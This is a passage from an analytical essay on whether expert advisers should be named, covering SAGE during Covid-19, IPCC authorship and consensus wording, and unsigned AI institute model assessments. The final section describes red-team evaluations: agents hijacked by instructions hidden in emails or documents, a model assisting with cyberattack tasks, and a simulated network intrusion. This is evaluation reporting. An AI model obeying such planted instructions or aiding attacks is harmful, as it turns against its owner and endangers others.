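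In *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups*, a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 4 April, Vallance (2020) gave two reasons for keeping the names secret. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, had advised secrecy for members' personal safety, and it also protected them from "lobbying and other forms of unwanted influence". Members were free to reveal that they had attended, and he promised to publish the names, with permission, once SAGE's work on the emergency had ended.

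Neither reason was very convincing. Whitty told MPs later that month that the security advice reflected SAGE's role in many kinds of emergency, including security emergencies, which Covid-19 was not. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) concluded that the advice did not justify a delay of more than three months.

The government had also treated similar groups differently. The names of the members of NERVTAG, a standing committee on new respiratory viruses, were public throughout. If lobbyists were a serious threat to SAGE, they were presumably a threat to NERVTAG too. The government's website listed the members of SPI-M, the group that models epidemics, in July 2019, but the list was gone by 24 March 2020.

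On 24 April the *Guardian* named 23 people who had attended SAGE. According to *Covid-19* (2020), a BMJ news report, they were 21 scientists and two political advisers to the prime minister, Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner. Officials were supposed to attend as observers, but the BMJ report described Cummings as an active participant in several meetings. On 27 April Vallance said that the government should be more willing to publish names sooner.

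| Date | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| 20 and 30 March 2020 | Some of the papers that SAGE had used |
| 24 April 2020 | The *Guardian*'s list of attendees |
| 4 May 2020 | The official list of participants |
| 29 May 2020 | Minutes of every meeting so far |
| From June 2020 | Minutes and papers, usually within two weeks of a meeting |
| By November 2021 | A register of participants' interests |

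The UK government published the official list of participants in *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE): Coronavirus (COVID-19) response* (2020), leaving out two people who had refused permission to be named. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, later told the public inquiry into the pandemic that all the participants had agreed, probably because he was remembering the general mood.

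SAGE used to publish its minutes after an emergency was over. This resembles Prat's rule of withholding advice until people can see the results, and it had worked tolerably for floods and volcanic ash. But SAGE met 105 times about Covid-19 between January 2020 and February 2022. If the government had kept to this practice, the public would have waited two years to learn who was advising on restrictions it had to obey every day.

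In the meantime, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE, a rival group of scientists who gave their advice in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London, told the inquiry that SAGE's initial secrecy was the main reason the group was formed.

### Specialities without names

Baroness Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, asked Wainwright whether the government could have revealed the advisers' specialities without naming them. He thought it might be a good approach, according to the inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023).

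Vallance had in effect tried this in his April 2020 letter. He gave the size of each expert group, such as 40 to 45 people in SPI-M and 18 in the group on behaviour. He said the experts came from more than 20 institutions, listed eight fields of expertise, and mentioned that Public Health England, then the national public health agency, took part.

Critics most wanted to know whether SAGE had enough expertise in controlling outbreaks, and the list of fields couldn't settle that. Vallance told journalists that at least four people from Public Health England attended every meeting. Allyson Pollock, a public health doctor at Newcastle University, replied that these were mostly microbiologists, not specialists in stopping diseases from spreading through a population. With the *Guardian*'s list, readers could look up each person's career and judge for themselves. A list of scientific specialities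 also wouldn't have revealed that the prime minister's chief political adviser was present.

### Interests after names

Publishing the names let outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but they had to do the research themselves. Thacker (2020), in *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, reports that the BMJ asked for SAGE members' financial declarations late that year. The Government Office for Science confirmed that every member had to make one and sent the journal a blank form. It refused to release the completed forms and said it was considering how to publish them within data protection law. As early as 2011, Members of Parliament had called for these declarations to be published.

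In September 2020 newspapers reported that Vallance, a former head of research at GSK, held about £600,000 of shares in the company, which had signed a vaccine deal with the government that July. The government replied that he had no say in vaccine contracts. Journalists could raise the possible conflict of interest only because they knew who held his post.

Rob Weissman, president of the American campaign group Public Citizen, told Thacker that this kind of secrecy is selective, because well-connected companies always find out who the advisers are. He offered no evidence that companies had identified SAGE's members, but they might have done so through existing ties like those on the flu committee, where companies had been funding or hiring several members for years.

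Disclosure rules can also miss influential people. Weissman thought US rules on advisory committees were much stronger than British ones. But the head of the US vaccine programme, a former GSK executive, did not have to disclose his interests, because the government had brought him in as an unpaid special adviser.

### Abuse of the scientists

Wainwright told the inquiry that publishing SAGE's advice was right, but that it brought the scientists more abuse, as he had feared. His office had to arrange counselling, security advice and help with the media. This is fairly strong testimony, because he had recommended publication and had little reason to exaggerate its harms.

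In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2025) describes the abuse that advisers faced and calls it wholly unacceptable. Newspaper photographers waited outside advisers' houses, and some coverage made it possible to identify a home address. Two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy, described threats to cut his family's throats, and the police asked the family to move out for a few days. Devi Sridhar, a public health professor who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and does not know whether she would serve again.

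It is harder to say how much of this came from publishing the names. Whitty and Van-Tam held public offices and appeared at televised briefings, so they would have been known even if SAGE's membership had stayed secret. The clearest evidence about the less famous members comes from Wainwright, who gave no figures.

Surveys of scientists give figures for abuse, but nobody can say how representative they are. In 2021 *Nature* published a survey of 321 scientists, most of whom had spoken to the media about Covid-19. About 15% had received death threats and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. But the scientists chose whether to answer, and those who had received abuse had more reason to respond. In 2022 *Science* surveyed researchers who had published on Covid-19. Of the 510 who replied, 38% reported some form of attack, from insults to death threats, but they were only about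 5% of the people contacted. If everyone who didn't reply had escaped abuse, the share among everyone contacted would be about 2%. Neither survey separated government advisers from other scientists, or compared named advisers with unnamed ones.

Ministers said some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett thinks this obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions and might also have contributed to the abuse. In April 2020 some SAGE members reportedly feared that ministers would use them as "human shields" in a future inquiry.

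Publishing the scientific advice drew even more attention to the scientists who gave it, because the government published almost no other advice. Economic and operational advice stayed private, so one group of experts seemed to the public to be deciding everything. Wainwright recommended being more open about the other advice rather than less open about SAGE's. Publishing a named scientist's judgment alongside the minister's reasons for accepting or rejecting it might expose the scientist to less anger, though no one has tested this.

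### Would fewer people serve?

In the peer review trials, the first effect of naming reviewers was that editors lost some of them. The inquiry's witnesses feared that naming would drive away pandemic advisers too. Whitty accepted that publishing scientific advice should be the default, but warned that naming scientists might leave the best of them "unable to take the risk of advising Government". Van-Tam expected people to turn down posts like his. He had considered resigning over hateful messages, according to Civil Service World's *Abuse could deter scientists from key roles in future crises, Van-Tam warns*.

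These are predictions about the next emergency. During this one, the government does not seem to have run short of advisers after it published their names. Vallance told MPs in July 2020, two months after the list appeared, that people asked to help in an emergency generally said yes. The official list kept growing, and a single update added 14 people to the modelling group. More than 350 scientists eventually contributed to SAGE's work, most of them unpaid. Still, people who join during one national crisis may refuse the next time, as Sridhar suggested she might, and a list of participants doesn't record who declined.

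Hallett wants to make advisers' work safer without returning to secrecy. She recommends giving them standard terms of appointment that include pay for time away from their jobs, support services, and advice on personal and online security.

### Did secrecy make SAGE more candid?

The best argument for keeping experts' names secret is that it lets them say unwelcome things. SAGE's early meetings are a possible test of this, because its members advised on the first lockdown while their names were secret.

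That advice does not look especially bold. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling which suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. According to the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, the inquiry found that the experts were cautious about lockdown in the first wave, and that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up trying to contain the virus.

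John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the inquiry that the modelling group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail. He wasn't sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have. The group was conservative in this way while its members' names were kept from the public.

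Keeping members' names from the public did not hide them from the government, whose opinion probably mattered more to them at the time. Vallance and Whitty chose who attended, and political advisers heard some of the discussion. If Edmunds and his colleagues were anticipating ministers' reactions, as his account suggests, a secret membership list could not have helped. A clear statement of the government's aims might have helped, and Hallett blames the lack of clear objectives for some of the modellers' caution.

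The test has two weaknesses. Nobody knows what SAGE would have said if its members had been publicly named, and it might have been even more cautious. Much of the delay also had nothing to do with candour, because testing was so limited that the experts did not know how far the virus had spread. BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, as saying it was clear by February that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service. He also said civil servants would have known of the concern. If he remembers correctly, at least some alarming advice was reaching officials, but he was speaking more than three years later, knowing how events had turned out.

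The Covid inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, covers planning before the pandemic. The Independent quotes its finding that advisory groups "did not have sufficient freedom and autonomy to express dissenting views". Critics often cite the report when they describe SAGE's early advice as groupthink, the tendency of like-minded people to stop questioning one another. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* (2024) explains that the groupthink in the report concerned the nature of the threats facing the country. The members of NERVTAG and SPI-M were public in those years, so the finding is poor evidence that secrecy causes groupthink, though it also shows that publishing a membership list doesn't prevent it.

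The second report points to a cause of limited dissent that has little to do with names, which is that advisers were recruited from a narrow group. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of invitees with SAGE's staff, and Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint people who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that people from two London institutions dominated the modelling group, and that its advice was less robust as a result. Members who share the same training and assumptions may have little dissent for secrecy or publicity to suppress. Hallett recommends a register of willing experts, which the government would refresh through open calls for applications. Publishing names helps indirectly, since outsiders can't complain that a panel is narrow until they know who is on it.

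### Members named, views unattributed

After May 2020 the public knew who belonged to SAGE and what the group had concluded, but not what any member had argued, because the minutes gave a consensus. At the end of each agenda item the chair summed up what he thought the group had agreed, and members could object. Officials then wrote the minutes and the two co-chairs approved them. Wainwright said that his office very rarely sent them to members for comment beforehand, although members occasionally asked for changes after receiving them.

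The government adopted this form of advice because of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In 2010 Deirdre Hine's review of the UK's response recommended that ministers receive a single, rounded statement of the science. Whitty told MPs in 2020 that it would not be very useful to give ministers 16 opinions and tell them to make up their minds. Van-Tam thought that ministers who heard a range of views would ask which expert to believe, and would end up relying on one person instead of a tested group judgment.

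The objection to consensus advice is that it can hide how much the experts disagreed. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist in the modelling group, said that seeking consensus narrowed ministers' options, and that presenting the majority's view as a consensus might have given an impression of groupthink. The Government Office for Science disagreed, telling the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that consensus advice did not require anyone to suppress dissent and that many participants had described robust discussions.

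Both accounts can be true, because members can argue freely in a meeting even if the minutes don't record the argument. Hallett found that the minutes excluded minority opinions that could have been significant, though she judged the consensus method effective on balance. Whitty and Vallance described the range of opinion to ministers in person, but that helped only the people in the room. Officials who observed the meetings could have challenged the minutes, but Hallett could not tell whether they generally felt able to.

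In Northern Ireland, neither the public nor the ministers who made the decisions received the advisory group's minutes. Arlene Foster, then First Minister, said she had little idea who was in the group or what it was doing. She thought elected representatives were entitled to understand the basis for dissenting views.

In Britain, the public saw each scientist's name on the list but only the group's conclusion in the minutes, so a member who had argued against a measure could receive abuse for supporting it. She also could not get credit if her objection later proved right. At the Bank of England, by contrast, Swati Dhingra's signed paragraph protects her from blame for a decision she opposed.

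However, attributing views could have made the abuse worse by showing hostile people whom to target. Central bankers are paid officials with security and press staff, while most SAGE members were academics helping alongside their ordinary jobs. Signed opinions might also have brought back some of the pressure to conform, this time from a frightened public instead of a committee chairman.

SAGE already had a way to express uncertainty without naming anyone. From 4 February 2020 it occasionally graded its conclusions as high, medium or low confidence. Whitty later said that it should have been more disciplined about this from the start. Hallett recommends that future minutes state the group's level of confidence and explain what causes the uncertainty. She also recommends that governments publish minutes and technical advice as early as possible, with exceptions for reasons such as personal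 safety and national security. In that recommendation, she does not say whether the experts' names should be published too.

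## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: named authors, agreed text

SAGE's members were named in one document and their group's conclusions were published in another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes names and conclusions together. Its 195 member governments commission large reports every few years on what researchers know about climate change, and each chapter names the scientists who wrote it. Readers still can't tell which author favoured or opposed a given sentence, so the advice is unattributed.

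Some critics think this process makes the panel understate the dangers of climate change. We can partly check this, because researchers have asked climate scientists for their own estimates of sea-level rise and published the answers without linking them to names.

### How an assessment is made

The panel divides its work among three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a small elected committee in each working group then chooses the authors from these nominees and from other experts it knows through their work. It must aim for a range of scientific views and a balance of regions, of sexes, and of newcomers and veterans. Lead authors are responsible for the content of their chapter and can recruit contributing authors.

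The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments. The panel keeps the drafts confidential until it has finished the report, then publishes them on its website with the comments and replies. For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC told reviewers that it would identify them in the public record. Readers can therefore see who made each comment, but the whole chapter team is responsible for the reply.

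The panel has never made a general rule about naming reviewers. When the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures, the leaders of the three working groups wanted reviewers to be named, but the task force that writes methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions had been using anonymous review. One government had told the IPCC that experience with anonymous review was good and that nobody had made a convincing case against it. The panel left the question out of its rules, so each group can choose.

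Author teams also have to agree on how sure they are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give them two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. The likelihood scale assigns probabilities to words, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics found that Fifth Assessment authors applied the scales inconsistently.

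Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. They don't ask teams to publish these assessments, so readers see only what the team agreed afterwards.

The agreed wording can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose that eight authors of a chapter see a 5% chance that the sea will rise by more than 1.5 metres, and two see a 25% chance. If they all think a rise below 0.5 metres is improbable, all ten can honestly sign a statement that the rise will "likely" be between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, because "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside that range. Readers could not tell from the statement that two authors thought a rise above 1.5 metres five times as probable as the others did.

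Governments then approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole without debating each sentence, and the cover of the full report must carry a statement that they have not approved it in detail. Lead authors must describe differing views that have significant scientific support. These are positions in the research literature, so readers don't learn which of the authors hold them.

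### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, because the profession values restraint and moderation. This is narrower than conservatism, because the bias is only towards reassurance.

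Their evidence comes from studies that compared the panel's projections with later measurements. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007 Arctic summer sea ice shrank to a record low that none of the models in that year's assessment had predicted. The panel's projections also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

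Brysse and colleagues also report cases that don't fit the pattern. The panel's first assessment projected more warming than occurred, and the projections in the next three were broadly in line with observed temperatures. Its 2007 statement on hurricanes was somewhat more forceful than the judgment of a later group of ten experts. The studies cover only a small share of climate projections, and some of them rely on much the same data.

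The panel's record on sea level looks better over a longer period. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared one of its projections from the mid-1990s with thirty years of measurements. The projected rise was almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by about 9. But the panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so the projection's accuracy was partly luck.

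Low projections don't show that scientists held anything back, because a candid scientist whose model lacks an important process can also predict too little. The authors were conservative only if they privately expected more than they wrote, and these comparisons contain no evidence of that. If the cause is a professional habit of restraint, anonymity might not change much, because scientists would apply the same standard whether or not they were named.

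Brysse and colleagues suggest another cause, fear of personal attack, that does depend on names. They mention Benjamin Santer, a lead author of the 1995 chapter that found a human influence on the climate. In a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the chapter's authors of improperly changing it after governments had accepted it, and Santer became the main target of the controversy that followed. The panel's leaders defended him and explained that the authors had made the changes in response to comments from governments and reviewers. As with SAGE, the public could blame an individual for a text that a group had agreed.

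### The West Antarctic ice sheet in the Fourth Assessment

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by several metres, and nobody knows how fast it might lose that ice. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and the panel's documents to find out why the panel stopped making projections for the ice sheet.

The Third Assessment, published in 2001, projected that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100 and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for its longer-term losses. While a new group of authors was writing the Fourth Assessment, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice relatively quickly, through processes that the models of the time did not include. The new authors could not agree on a credible figure, so they gave none for either the short or the long term.

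They still needed a table of projected sea-level rise, so they assumed that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at the recently observed rate, and they labelled the table "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Its projections for the 2090s ran from 0.18 to 0.59 metres, compared with 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100 in the previous assessment. The authors had become less certain about the ice, but readers saw a narrower range. O'Reilly and colleagues think that many readers remembered the numbers and overlooked the caveat.

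The people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, so this was not a case of dissenters being silenced. The researchers attribute the outcome mainly to the new data, but also to new writing teams and to the way the panel divided the subject among chapters. They suggest that the panel's authors could have published the range of possible figures and said plainly that they had not agreed.

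The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the panel, reached a similar view. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, Curry (2012) quoted the study at length and saw no misconduct by the authors. She thought the Third Assessment had been overconfident and the Fourth had failed to explain the change. She would have included every plausible scenario, with a rough judgment of its likelihood.

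### Individual estimates beside the panel's ranges

Several teams have asked scientists directly how far the sea will rise. In 2014 Benjamin Horton and colleagues published a survey of 90 researchers who had written repeatedly on sea level, and in 2020 they published another with 106. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the results of a structured elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates, with 22 ice-sheet specialists. The specialists estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. Bamber's team gave more weight to those who had done well on test questions, then added the other causes of sea-level rise. Neither Horton's team nor Bamber's linked an estimate to a named person.

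The table gives the range in which each group thought the rise by 2100 would probably fall, in metres.

| Source | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, Fifth Assessment (2013) | 0.28–0.61 | 0.52–0.98 |
| Horton's first survey (2014) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Panel, special report on the oceans (2019) | 0.29–0.59 | 0.61–1.10 |
| Bamber's elicitation (2019) | 0.49–0.98 | 0.79–1.74 |
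| Horton's second survey (2020) | 0.30–0.65 | 0.63–1.32 |
| Panel, Sixth Assessment, main range (2021) | 0.32–0.62 | 0.63–1.01 |
| Panel, Sixth Assessment, low-confidence range (2021) | 0.32–0.79 | 0.63–1.60 |

For low emissions, the second survey's range is nearly the same as the Sixth Assessment's main range. For high emissions, the lower ends match, but the survey's upper end is 31 centimetres higher. The scientists who answered anonymously disagreed with the panel mainly about how far the sea could rise in a very hot future, which depends heavily on the ice sheets.

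The elicitation shows a larger gap, and its specialists gave a 5% chance to a rise above 2.38 metres in the hot scenario. But the two unnamed groups also disagree with each other. The upper end of Bamber's main range is 42 centimetres above that of Horton's second survey, which is more than the difference between the survey and the panel. The method and the choice of experts seem to matter at least as much as whether the experts are named.

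The comparison has other weaknesses. Bamber's hot scenario assumed 5°C of warming by 2100, somewhat more than the panel's best estimate for its highest emissions. The groups measured the rise from slightly different starting years. Horton's and Bamber's ranges cover exactly the middle two-thirds of the probability, while the panel's "likely" means a probability of at least two-thirds.

### Consensus, governments, evidence rules or names

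Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, consider the panel as a model for AI. They mention accusations that its pursuit of political compromise has made its predictions too optimistic, but give no example. In the ice-sheet case, the scientists made the decision themselves. Governments do have some influence on the chapters, because authors may have to change an accepted chapter to match the approved summary. Authors may also write with the approval meeting in mind, and the published comments wouldn't reveal this.

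The panel's rules on evidence explain more of this caution than named authorship does. Authors must base their judgments mainly on the strength of published evidence and the level of agreement in it. If no accepted model represents a process, they have little to cite, whereas someone answering a survey can rely on a hunch. The same scientist could honestly give a higher figure in a survey than in a chapter, even if both were signed. An anonymous author who followed the panel's rules would probably give the same cautious range.

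The need to agree also matters, but its effect depends on how a team handles disagreement. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that other Fourth Assessment authors reacted differently to the same problem. Those who assessed climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, showed the full spread of plausible values. The working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in it. All these authors worked under the same rules on names and government approval, so those rules can't explain why only some withheld a number.

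The Sixth Assessment gives a similar reason to doubt that names are decisive. It kept its main range narrow but added a second, low-confidence range, which drew on Bamber's elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. Its summary, which governments approved line by line, stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Named scientists and 195 governments had agreed to publish a dramatic possibility, which they could do without endorsing it as their central view.

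Later research shows that the more alarming figure isn't necessarily more accurate. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) describes a Dartmouth College study that used high-resolution models of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that its rapid collapse this century was highly unlikely. In the college's article, which SciTechDaily republished, Mathieu Morlighem, one of the researchers, said that the physics behind the panel's extreme projection was inaccurate, and worried that planners were using it to decide on sea walls and relocations. He stressed that all his team's projections still showed the ice sheet retreating rapidly.

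Nobody seems to have asked the same climate scientists for both signed and unsigned estimates, so the effect of names on the gap remains unmeasured. It could be small because the panel credits authors by chapter, so an author who argues for a wide range doesn't have to defend it alone in public. The author still has to persuade colleagues, and would have to even if the panel hid the list of authors.

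### What the panel's authors reply

Some of the panel's authors reject the idea that its reports systematically understate the risk. In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the panel's emphasis on consensus had led it to neglect less certain but more extreme possibilities, citing the West Antarctic ice sheet as an example. The next year Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the panel's working group on physical science, and four fellow authors defended the report in a letter to the journal.

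The summary does support part of their defence. Its text outside the table stated that larger rises could not be excluded, and that the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if the extra ice flow grew in step with global temperature.

After the Fifth Assessment, John Church, Peter Clark and others who had written its sea-level chapter pointed out in *Science* that there was roughly a one-in-three chance of a rise outside their "likely" range, so the top of that range was not a worst case. They had not given probabilities for higher levels because they thought the evidence was too weak.

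These replies are a good answer to the charge of concealment, since the authors stated the uncertainty in public, but they are a weaker defence of the format. A city planning a sea wall needs to know the chance of an extreme rise in sea level even when the evidence is poor, which is why Mastrandrea and colleagues had encouraged authors to describe such outcomes. The low-confidence range in the Sixth Assessment came closer to meeting that need.

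### Rules for the Seventh Assessment

The panel has begun its Seventh Assessment without changing how it attributes judgments. In March 2026 the IPCC (2026) published a list of twelve topics that its leading scientists wanted to prioritise in a review of its rules. They included the selection of authors, conflicts of interest, the use of AI, and the status of chapter scientists, who assist author teams but have no formal standing in the rules. None of the twelve would let readers see which author holds which view, or let a lead author record a dissent from a chapter.

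Nineteen delegations then sent the IPCC their own suggestions, several of them about disagreement. India and Saudi Arabia wanted the panel's workshop reports to show where views diverged, though this would not apply to the assessment chapters. Britain proposed voting on procedural questions when consensus fails, while India insisted that no report should be published without consensus. Russia wanted the panel to give priority to experts nominated by governments, which would give governments more control over whose names appear.

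The delegations did not agree on what to change and put off the review to future sessions, according to the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026). The Seventh Assessment's authors are therefore writing under procedures that the panel last amended in 2013. According to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), the panel selected them in August 2025, and governments failed again in October 2026 to agree on a timetable for the reports. At a virtual session in December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget but postponed the timetable once more, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

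## Government AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report: who signs

Each chapter of a climate assessment lists the scientists who wrote it, but the British and American institutes that test AI models mostly publish under the institute's name alone. CAISI (2026), which judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American ones, lists no individual authors. Neither does CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) or *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a third Chinese model.

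Staff do use their names elsewhere. On UK AISI's blog, director Adam Beaumont reviewed 2025 and chief scientist Geoffrey Irving explained why he had joined. The institute's study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science* with Kobi Hackenburg as first author. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides on how the US government should respond when AI systems fail, lists both authors' names and employers, including CAISI for Cihon.

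| Publication | In whose name | How it expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | The centre | 95% ranges; "about 8 months" |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | The centre | Error ranges; "probably" |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Both institutes | 95% ranges; "preliminary" |
| UK AISI on how far open models trail closed ones, July 2026 | The institute | A range of 4 to 7 months |
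| UK AISI on filtering the training data of biology models, October 2026 | The institute | "not necessarily durable" |
| AISI on lessons from its evaluations, October 2024 | The institute | A list of open questions |
| Persuasion study in *Science*, December 2025 | Its authors | Statistical ranges |
| UK AISI's review of 2025 | The director | – |
| Post on joining AISI, October 2024 | The chief scientist | – |
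| Raunak and Cihon's slides, May 2026 | Two officials | – |

Names therefore appear on personal posts, slides and academic papers, but the institutes leave them off assessments of a particular company's product, which are the publications most likely to anger someone. None of the three reports on Chinese models identifies a lead author or the official who approved it. The heads of both institutes are public figures, so they are broadly accountable, but outsiders cannot tell who decided that the evidence supported a given sentence.

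Any disagreement in these three reports is with the developer, and none of them mentions a difference of opinion among the staff. AISI has been more willing to publish other people's disagreements. In 2024 it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about their differing predictions of how far AI will automate AI research, and posted the results on its blog.

### One assessment taken apart

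The GLM-5.2 assessment is worth examining closely because CAISI tried to keep its judgments separate from its results. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Each main chapter of the assessment opens with a box that has separate rows for CAISI's overall view, its test results and the developer's claims. Even so, the results rows contain some interpretation.

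| Statement in the assessment | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that involved building a cyberattack | Measurement | Ten tasks |
| It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Measurement | 41 known flaws in the code behind the Chrome browser |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of hacking puzzles | Estimate | A statistical model, which filled in the puzzles that CAISI did not run |
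| GLM-5.2's cyber abilities are similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Judgment | Scores from several tests, combined by a statistical model |
| It is probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models | Judgment | 31 known attacks, and an automated search for new ones |
| Its safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks | Judgment | 30 openly malicious requests, most of which it refused, and the ten attack-building tasks |

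An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that make the agent do something its owner never asked for. None of the known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran software that kept generating new attacks, and the model withstood them for longer than the other open-weight models did. But that second test used one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

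In the chapter on hijacking, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 "is probably more robust" than other open-weight models. In the executive summary, CAISI wrote only that the model "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Two people may have disagreed about how much the test showed, or one person may have written the summary more carefully. CAISI doesn't attach a number to either phrase, whereas the climate panel's scale ties words such as "likely" to probabilities.

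The measurements also depend on CAISI's choices. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplies, and CAISI chose to use the prompt. It tested the American models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, which shows the most they can do but differs from what the public can use. These choices are sensible and CAISI disclosed them, but another team could reasonably have made different ones.

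Small discrepancies then become hard to resolve. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), released the assessment on 17 July, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4% (±0.9) on ExploitBench. Six days later, the joint report on Kimi K3 listed GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test, without explaining the difference. The two teams may have set up the test differently, and the gap doesn't change which model came out ahead, but an outside researcher who wanted to know the reason would have no named person to ask.

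Trust matters most when outsiders can't repeat a test. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI answered that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI built itself. It keeps this kind of test private so that developers can't train their models on the questions. Readers therefore have to trust the people who wrote the test, but they have only CAISI's reputation to judge them by.

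### How test scores become "eight months"

The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro sounds like a measurement, but CAISI reached it in several steps. It gave its model tests in five areas, among them cyber, software engineering and mathematics. It then combined the results by item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. Each AI model counts as a pupil and each task as a question. On the scale that CAISI uses for its charts, the method amounts to

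P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek has an even chance of solving it. DeepSeek's overall performance resembled that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the trend lines through the best American and Chinese models were also about eight months apart.

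CAISI gave each of the five areas equal weight, and that choice affects how far behind DeepSeek appears. In mathematics DeepSeek was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5, but on CAISI's private software test it scored 44% against 78%. Giving software more weight than mathematics would therefore make DeepSeek look further behind. DeepSeek's own figures, from tests it selected, put it level with models only two months old.

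CAISI committed to a list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not choose the ones that made a Chinese model look weak. A signature would only have told readers whom to blame for a biased selection. The commitment did not settle how much each area should count, or whether a lag in months is a good summary of how dangerous or useful a model is.

In the joint report on Kimi K3, the institutes make the bolder inference that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way into the network. They had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded once in ten attempts. One success is enough to show that the model can complete the attack. But with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so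 one careful evaluator could describe the model as "capable" and another as "rarely successful". The institutes also caution that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers had deliberately included.

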